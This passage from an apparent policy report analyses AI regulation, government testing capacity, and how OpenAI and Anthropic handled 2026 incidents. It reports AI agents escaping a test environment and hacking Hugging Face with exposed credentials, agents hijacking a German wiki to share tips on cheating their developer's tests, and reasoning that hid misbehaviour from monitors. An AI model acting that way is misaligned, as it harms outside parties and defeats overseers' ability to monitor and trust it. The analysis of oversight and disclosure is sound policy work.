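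Pending federal bills would close part of the gap. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June, comes closest to covering this case. It would require reports on internal models that have shown they can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. But as IFP quotes the bill, the requirement applies to abilities a model shows "when unprompted". In the example, the model does research because staff tell it to, so the company could argue that it has nothing to report.

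The FRONTIER Act, from July, is broader. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that increase with the size of the developer and include independent audits. The bill would also require incident reports within 72 hours and regular confidential summaries of risks from internal use, sent to the Department of Commerce. The federal government would then receive roughly what California receives now. An auditor would probably notice a doubling in research speed, but it might not appear in the summaries.

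### What the testing bodies can see

Governments also learn about models through voluntary testing. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, also works with companies under voluntary agreements.

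The two bodies jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that autumn. They examined its abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and the strength of its safeguards. Government testers have therefore looked at skills relevant to self-improvement for at least two years.

But a test of a finished model can't show how much the model speeds up a company's research, because that also depends on how many copies the company runs, how much compute it gives them and what its staff still have to do. METR needed about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff to estimate the change in the company's pace of research. The federal scheme's 30 days are less than half that time, and they come at the end of development, when the company may already have been using the model for months.

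A lack of money and staff also limits these bodies. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year and has recommended increasing its staff to 184. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, has suggested $50–100 million. For comparison, Britain gave the task force that became its institute an initial £100 million in 2023.

Even $84 million would be a small budget by industry standards. If 184 officials used AI agents as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher did in October, at $2,400 a day each, they would spend it all in 190 days, before paying any salaries. Government testers don't need to do as much research as a company, but they may still need a lot of AI to check a large volume of AI-written work.

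IFP considers CAISI's authority more important than its size. It wants CAISI to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, and to place staff inside the companies. The June order instead made the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models to cover. It did not mention CAISI, although it had agencies consult the Secretary of Commerce through the head of CAISI's parent agency. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* likewise lists the NSA and other security agencies among those responsible for the scheme. These security agencies are well placed to judge models' hacking ability, but they have less reason to track how AI companies organise their research.

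### How Washington answered the companies

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed their employees' request for US help in building the means to slow AI, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). The White House, by contrast, had recently shortened the review period in its June order. An earlier draft would have set a 90-day period, but Trump cancelled the signing on May 21 over concerns that the order "could dull America's edge on AI technology". The Next Web describes the draft review as mandatory and IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes it as voluntary, but both report that the final version cut the period to 30 days.

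The administration also wants to remove duties that states have already imposed. DWT explains that an earlier executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and that SB 53 and the RAISE Act could be prime targets. If these challenges succeeded before Congress passed a replacement, the companies would be free of most of the few reporting duties they now have in the United States.

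The public appeals by company leaders in September didn't visibly change this. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported three days later that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Vice President JD Vance acknowledged the appeals in a remark quoted in the headline of TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance*, but the remark doesn't commit the government to anything.

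The government also has an economic reason to hesitate. An expert interviewed by the Council on Foreign Relations said that investment in AI could reach 2.5% of US economic output next year, so decisions that hurt AI companies would probably affect the whole economy. A president who ordered a slowdown would risk being blamed for a recession.

Congress has shown more interest but has passed no law. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. A bill that passed both chambers would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

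### China's part in any agreement

The companies appealed mainly to the US government, but a worldwide limit would also need China's agreement. The two governments have a dialogue on AI, and IFP proposes using it to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of checking compliance. They have not agreed on rules for automated research.

China's regulation has a gap like Europe's. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services that companies offer to the public, and exempt research and development that isn't offered to the public. Chinese officials can demand information from domestic companies in other ways, so Beijing may know more about DeepSeek's research than Washington knows about OpenAI's. That knowledge would help an agreement only if China shared it or let others verify it.

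### The Institute for Progress's plan

IFP proposes 23 ways to prepare the US government without slowing AI now. It wants officials to decide in advance which kinds of automated research would pose severe risks, and at what level. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move staff and chips to other work, such as safety research, defences against AI-enabled attacks or new uses for existing models.

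Suppose a company uses 40% of its compute for automated research and crosses a threshold. Under this plan, it might move half of that compute to serving customers and testing safeguards. The company would keep earning money from its chips, which makes the plan easier to accept than a pause. But the plan might slow self-improvement less than you would expect from those numbers, because some safety research also makes models more capable.

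Under IFP's proposal, CAISI would write the guidelines with the companies, outside evaluators and others. The guidelines would cover how much human oversight automated research needs and how to divide resources between safety and capability. IFP doesn't ask anyone to commit to following them yet. It thinks the main benefit would come from planning together for the immediate aftermath of a sudden jump in capability.

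Much of the plan concerns verification. IFP thinks that the US could enforce limits on its own companies today by threatening legal action, but that a reliable agreement with other countries would probably need stronger ways to check compliance. It proposes that CAISI and industry build test sites for monitoring hardware and a data centre whose activities outsiders can fully verify. Intelligence agencies would develop ways to monitor computing in other countries without those countries' help. This work would take time, so there is good reason to start before anyone knows whether an agreement will be necessary.

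IFP's transparency proposals are more cautious than their title suggests. IFP lists many figures that companies should publish, including how fast their models are improving and how much of their compute goes to each kind of work, but it would keep these disclosures voluntary. Compulsory public disclosure would focus on how companies manage risk. The company in the example could therefore still keep its doubled speed from the public, though the incident reporting bill that IFP supports might require it to tell the government.

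IFP also wants to tighten controls on chips and chipmaking equipment so that the US has a longer lead and more time to manage the risks. This could conflict with its proposals for cooperation, because China may be less willing to negotiate limits with a country trying to keep it behind. However, a larger American lead would also give China more reason to want a deal.

### The case against regulation

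David Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" is weaker against SB 53, the RAISE Act and the FRONTIER Act because all three give larger developers more duties. New York also makes large developers pay for its new oversight office. A startup with $40 million in revenue wouldn't have to publish a framework or send quarterly summaries, even if it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations.

Regulation could help large companies in less obvious ways. They would have the most influence over CAISI's guidelines, because officials would depend on their expertise. IFP also suggests that CAISI pay frontier companies for priority safety and security work, including by subsidising compute for alignment teams. This might produce useful research, but it would give public money to companies that already have the most chips.

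The argument about China is stronger against some rules than others. A quarterly summary takes some staff time and hardly slows research. A 90-day review before release delays revenue, but the company can keep using the model internally. A halt to training would reduce an American lead unless Chinese developers stopped too. The White House's concern about America's edge is therefore a serious argument against a unilateral halt, but a weak one against requiring companies to tell the government how fast their research is going. Reporting creates some risk, because a government file on the most capable internal models would attract foreign spies.

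IFP warns that if the government waits, a frightening event could lead politicians to rush through crude measures, such as a proposed ban on AI data centres. Such a ban would stop companies from using AI for medicine or cyberdefence as well as for self-improvement. Companies that dislike regulation might therefore prefer modest rules now to harsh ones later, though rules written this early could target the wrong dangers.

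### Willingness or capacity

The US government is currently doing less than the companies to establish reporting and outside checks. OpenAI and Anthropic have published data that no law required, and Anthropic's chief executive has called for government powers over his own company that Congress hasn't granted. The immediate problem is a lack of political will rather than expertise. Congress could, without hiring anyone new, require a company to report that its research had doubled in speed, though it would need experts to check the report.

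The AI Office found the companies' voluntary documents insufficient, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Both examples suggest that companies cooperate more readily when they can choose what to reveal. A legal duty to report would remove that choice, so their response to a specific bill would be better evidence of their willingness to cooperate than another general appeal.

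To enforce a joint slowdown, a government would need political will, but also inspectors who understand automated research, access to the companies' systems and a way to check on Chinese developers. IFP judges that the US government lacks the institutions to keep up with automated research or to coordinate a response. Building them could take years, but the AI Futures Project expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027.

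## How companies have behaved when coordination was tested

Several times in 2026, AI companies had to decide how much to tell outsiders, whether to stop work, and whether to do what a government asked. No company had made a binding promise to slow down alongside its rivals, so no such promise was tested. But these decisions often required companies to give something up, so they are better evidence of how companies would behave than essays and endorsements are.

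### OpenAI and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates from OpenAI's investigation.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 11–13 | The attack peaks |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it |
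| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the attack has affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An OpenAI monitoring tool flags unusual activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents are responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes its full report |

Tom's Hardware reported a gap of ten days between the attack and OpenAI's admission. OpenAI says it didn't know about the attack for the first nine days and came forward within about a day of finding out. The delay therefore shows poor monitoring more than secrecy. Poor monitoring is still a serious problem for coordination, because a company can't report an incident or pause in response until it notices the incident.

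OpenAI also had little to gain from staying silent. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had already reported the attack to law enforcement, so investigators might have traced it to OpenAI anyway.

OpenAI (2026) then notified the maker of the software whose flaw the agents had exploited. It also said that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services, and that it would keep notifying the services' owners. It gave Hugging Face access to its models for cyberdefence and isolated the internal prototype that had taken part in the attack. The prototype was never meant for release, so OpenAI lost a research tool but did not have to withdraw a product.

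Fortune (2026) reported on July 24 that AI executives were demanding details and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions. About five weeks after its first statement, OpenAI published the 37-page technical report it had promised. The report left out the exact instructions that OpenAI's researchers had given the agents.

On the same day, METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis at OpenAI's request. OpenAI let them check part of its account by giving them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and METR called this "an excellent precedent". But OpenAI asked them to examine only July 7 to July 13, although the activity that led to the attack began in May. The analysis therefore could not explain why OpenAI had missed the earlier signs. OpenAI conceded that some of those signs could have led to an earlier response.

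### The incident OpenAI did not disclose

Between May and June, other OpenAI agents had taken over DseWiki, a German wiki for programmers, and used it to exchange tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that a group called the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on the site, which had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that outsiders noticed only in late August. The collective published its findings on September 4, and OpenAI acknowledged the next day that it had not disclosed the episode.

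Some of OpenAI's staff had known for weeks. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) relays a Reuters report in which unnamed employees said that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. In Nolan's account, OpenAI denied only that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which does not address the accusation about executives.

On July 28, OpenAI said it had found no other activity as severe or as large as the Hugging Face attack, which had compromised a whole platform. This may have been accurate, since writing thousands of posts on a neglected wiki is arguably less severe, but the statement left out the wiki posts, and a reader could easily have concluded that there was nothing else to report. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had asked OpenAI directly whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer.

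The European Commission did receive an incident report about the wiki. EU law gives developers 15 days to report serious incidents and two days for the worst ones. The Commission wouldn't say when the report arrived. If it arrived before September 4, OpenAI told a regulator with legal powers something it withheld from Congress and the public, which would be strong evidence that legal duties work better than requests. If it arrived later, the legal duty had little effect in this case.

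OpenAI said in its defence that the industry has no standard for disclosing unintended behaviour by its models, and it promised to publish a framework within weeks. By November it was publishing short "misalignment reports", and dprkay linked to one about the July breach of OpenAI's own research systems. But OpenAI still decides which incidents qualify. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that voluntary disclosure "has its limits" and that a law covering every company would last longer.

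### What OpenAI paused

On July 20, OpenAI shut down the service that let models run code during training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on August 18 that its largest planned run was still on hold. Smaller training runs and tests continued.

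OpenAI estimates that the monitoring in its new safeguards takes about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored. A competitor that monitored nothing could therefore run 20% more agents on the same chips. Disadvantages like this make companies reluctant to take precautions alone. OpenAI accepted it without an agreement, and says it won't pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

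On August 7, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that its new model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it imposed a second restriction that required researchers to run Astra only in more secure environments. In the following week, OpenAI recorded a further 59.2% fall in the processors (GPUs) allocated to reinforcement learning with Astra-class models. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

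These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using roughly a quarter of the processors. For every 1,000 in use beforehand, the change looks like this:

| Models | Before | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Astra class | 255 | 104 |
| All others | 745 | 873 |
| Total | 1,000 | 977 |

The restriction sharply reduced work on one class of model, but about 98% of the processors stayed busy because OpenAI's researchers had found other uses for them. If several companies agreed to stop training their most capable models but set no limit on other work, each could move its chips to experiments with smaller models, look for better algorithms, and apply them to a large model as soon as the agreement ended. A limit on total research compute would prevent this, as would a rule on how companies may use the freed chips.

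OpenAI drew a similar lesson and wrote that discussions about the pace of AI should cover what happens to restricted compute. But the figures cover only one week and one kind of training. OpenAI was also trying to make Astra secure rather than do less research, so it had no reason to leave chips idle. A company that had agreed to slow down might behave differently.

The restrictions didn't keep Astra from the public for long. OpenAI began releasing it as GPT-6 Astra in early September, about six weeks after the July shutdown. Kahn notes that it was the first model OpenAI had rated a critical cybersecurity risk. OpenAI also found in its own tests that the model's written reasoning revealed much less about possible misbehaviour than before.

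### Why one company's pause says little about a joint one

OpenAI paused because its own systems had failed, and continuing without repairs risked another attack, lawsuits and the loss of its research infrastructure. In the two-company example from game theory, a company that expects enough harm from continuing is better off pausing whatever its rival does. OpenAI may have been in that position for two weeks. If so, its pause shows that the company can stop quickly when it has to and that staff will comply, but not that it trusts its competitors.

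A joint pause would be harder. A company whose own models had caused no visible trouble would have to stop because others had promised to stop too, and keep to it even as it gave up more by waiting. Two weeks is also shorter than the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested.

Anthropic did not join the pause. It said it had no need to slow down, but less than four weeks later, in September, Amodei called for the whole field to slow down. Both positions can be sincere, since a security failure at OpenAI doesn't mean Anthropic had the same weakness. Still, Anthropic's decision not to pause was the closest thing to a natural test of whether one leading company would follow another.

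### Anthropic's August risk report

Anthropic faced a difficult choice about how to describe its own acceleration. In an August 14 report on the risks from the models it had as of July 15, the company said AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". A doubling in the pace of progress is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's safety framework.

METR also saw a private version, which was less certain. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's central estimate was just under two and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from Anthropic's figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

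The public wording was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty, which a government would have wanted to know about. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Readers learned this on November 5, 12 weeks after the report came out. In that time, a company working at twice the old pace would make what used to be almost six months of progress.

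Nobody outside Anthropic would have known about the difference if the company had not given METR the private version. Anthropic also published some embarrassing facts in an August report. It raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", disclosed an unreleased model that it had no plans to sell, and admitted to a gap of about eleven months in its protection against biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* presents that gap as the most serious disclosure in the report.

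METR's earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic kept working with METR and later gave it more access.

The terms of the reviews also changed during the year. In October, METR reviewed the August report's section on misaligned models under an older arrangement that let Anthropic veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal risk report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and described their review as "relatively lightweight". METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's feedback, but Anthropic did not veto or redact anything.

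METR controlled its own conclusions in the November assessment of research speed, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence. Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason was that the details could speed up rivals, which is a dilemma for anyone who wants a slower race. Giving the evidence confidentially to a government body would avoid most of that danger and still let someone other than METR check the conclusions.

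The next test will be what Anthropic does if it decides it has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to change or ignore a threshold if crossing it seems harmless, and to act as if they had crossed one if a model is obviously dangerous. On that view, companies will follow their own judgement of the danger rather than their published thresholds. A joint agreement would need binding thresholds, because rivals can't rely on each other's private judgement.

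### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic insisted on two exceptions: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued in March.

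OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order and said the agreement included similar limits. If so, Anthropic's stand may have helped establish them. But the timing also showed that a company that refuses a government can quickly lose the work to a competitor.

The dispute shows that Anthropic will give up government business to keep a promise about safety, and that it won't automatically give officials the final say when they demand it. Amodei's later request for a law that could stop Anthropic from training a model is consistent with this, because a law would also apply to its rivals and would add restrictions on AI rather than remove them. But after the dispute, Anthropic has reason to worry about how officials would use the power to stop its research. It may cooperate less readily with this administration than its general support for regulation suggests.

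### Conduct since September

The companies whose leaders endorsed a slower pace on September 12 have become more open since then. Anthropic has promised outside evaluators much deeper access, and OpenAI signed agreements with evaluators in November. OpenAI also continued to publish figures about automated research, as it had promised, and both companies released their records of pretraining loss.

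Companies kept releasing new models. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in late September, about two weeks after Amodei's essay, and OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra. However, releases are a poor measure of a slowdown, because a company may have finished most of a model's training months earlier.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) contrasts METR's finding with what Anthropic's leaders were asking for. But METR's estimate covers the year to October 2026, and only the last few weeks of that year came after Amodei's essay, so it can't show whether Anthropic changed course in September. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they have since delayed some training. The best check would be to repeat METR's assessment in early 2027 and look at how much compute each company used for research each month since the summer.

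There is no public sign that any company slowed down because another did. Amodei's essay proposed limits on the rate of progress, but the companies have not announced a shared limit or said who would enforce one.

### Cooperation between companies

Rival companies have worked together on narrower problems. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models for misaligned behaviour and published the results. That year, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. These arrangements show that competitors can exchange some sensitive information, but neither required a company to reveal how fast its research was going or to change its plans.

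Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the broadest outside check so far, a pilot in early 2026 in which METR assessed the risk that AI agents inside the companies would escape human control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. That is more open than Anthropic's November assessment, which was heavily redacted. Companies may find it easier to be open about whether their agents might misbehave than about what makes their research fast.

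Here the companies cooperated through METR rather than with one another. This may suit them, because a contract with a shared evaluator carries less antitrust risk than a direct agreement. The arrangement could also help them carry out a joint slowdown, since a trusted evaluator could tell each company whether the others were complying without revealing their secrets. METR has already tested the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their internal agents. Its listed partners in risk assessments also include Amazon, but not Elon Musk's SpaceXAI or any Chinese developer.

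METR still depends on companies for access, and a company can decline the next assessment. To enforce an agreement, METR will need a right of access that companies cannot revoke.

### What the public cases leave out

Both OpenAI incidents became public because they left traces outside the company. Hugging Face noticed an intruder, and the posts on the wiki were public. If agents had misbehaved only on OpenAI's internal network, there would have been no victim to complain and no public page to reconstruct.

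A company can look more open than it is because the public can't see the internal incidents it doesn't disclose. Suppose a company discloses all ten of its incidents that affect outsiders, but only two of its ten internal ones. The public sees twelve incidents and may conclude that the company reports everything, when it actually reports 60%. Automated research happens almost entirely inside companies, so the undisclosed incidents are the ones the public would learn most from about self-improvement.

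Other gaps in the record make companies look worse. If one company quietly warns another about a vulnerability, or delays a training run without announcing it, nobody reports it. Companies also send California confidential summaries of the risks from internal use of their models. The cases that attract attention tend to be failures, since journalists have more reason to investigate a hidden incident than a routine report to a regulator.

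Optimists and doubters can accept all of these facts and still expect different behaviour.

| Event | An optimist's reading | A doubter's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face incident | OpenAI came forward within a day of learning the cause | The victim had already gone to the police |
| Wiki incident | Exposure led OpenAI to publish regular reports | OpenAI stayed silent until outsiders found out |
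| OpenAI's pause | A leading company stopped training without an order | It lasted two weeks, and Astra came out in early September |
| Anthropic's risk report | Anthropic gave a critic the private version | The public version left out the most important doubt |

The optimist has the better case on reporting and outside checks. Companies gave evaluators more access in the autumn than in the spring, and continued to give them access after critical reviews. The wiki incident is the strongest evidence against relying on this openness, because OpenAI withheld information even after members of Congress asked for it.

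Doubters have the better case on whether companies would slow down together, mainly because optimists have no example of it. OpenAI paused after an accident of its own, and Anthropic did not follow. Optimists can reply that nobody had proposed a joint pause in July and that the companies had no way to verify one. A better test would be whether a company held back a model that had caused no trouble because a rival had agreed to do the same, and let an evaluator confirm that it had done so.
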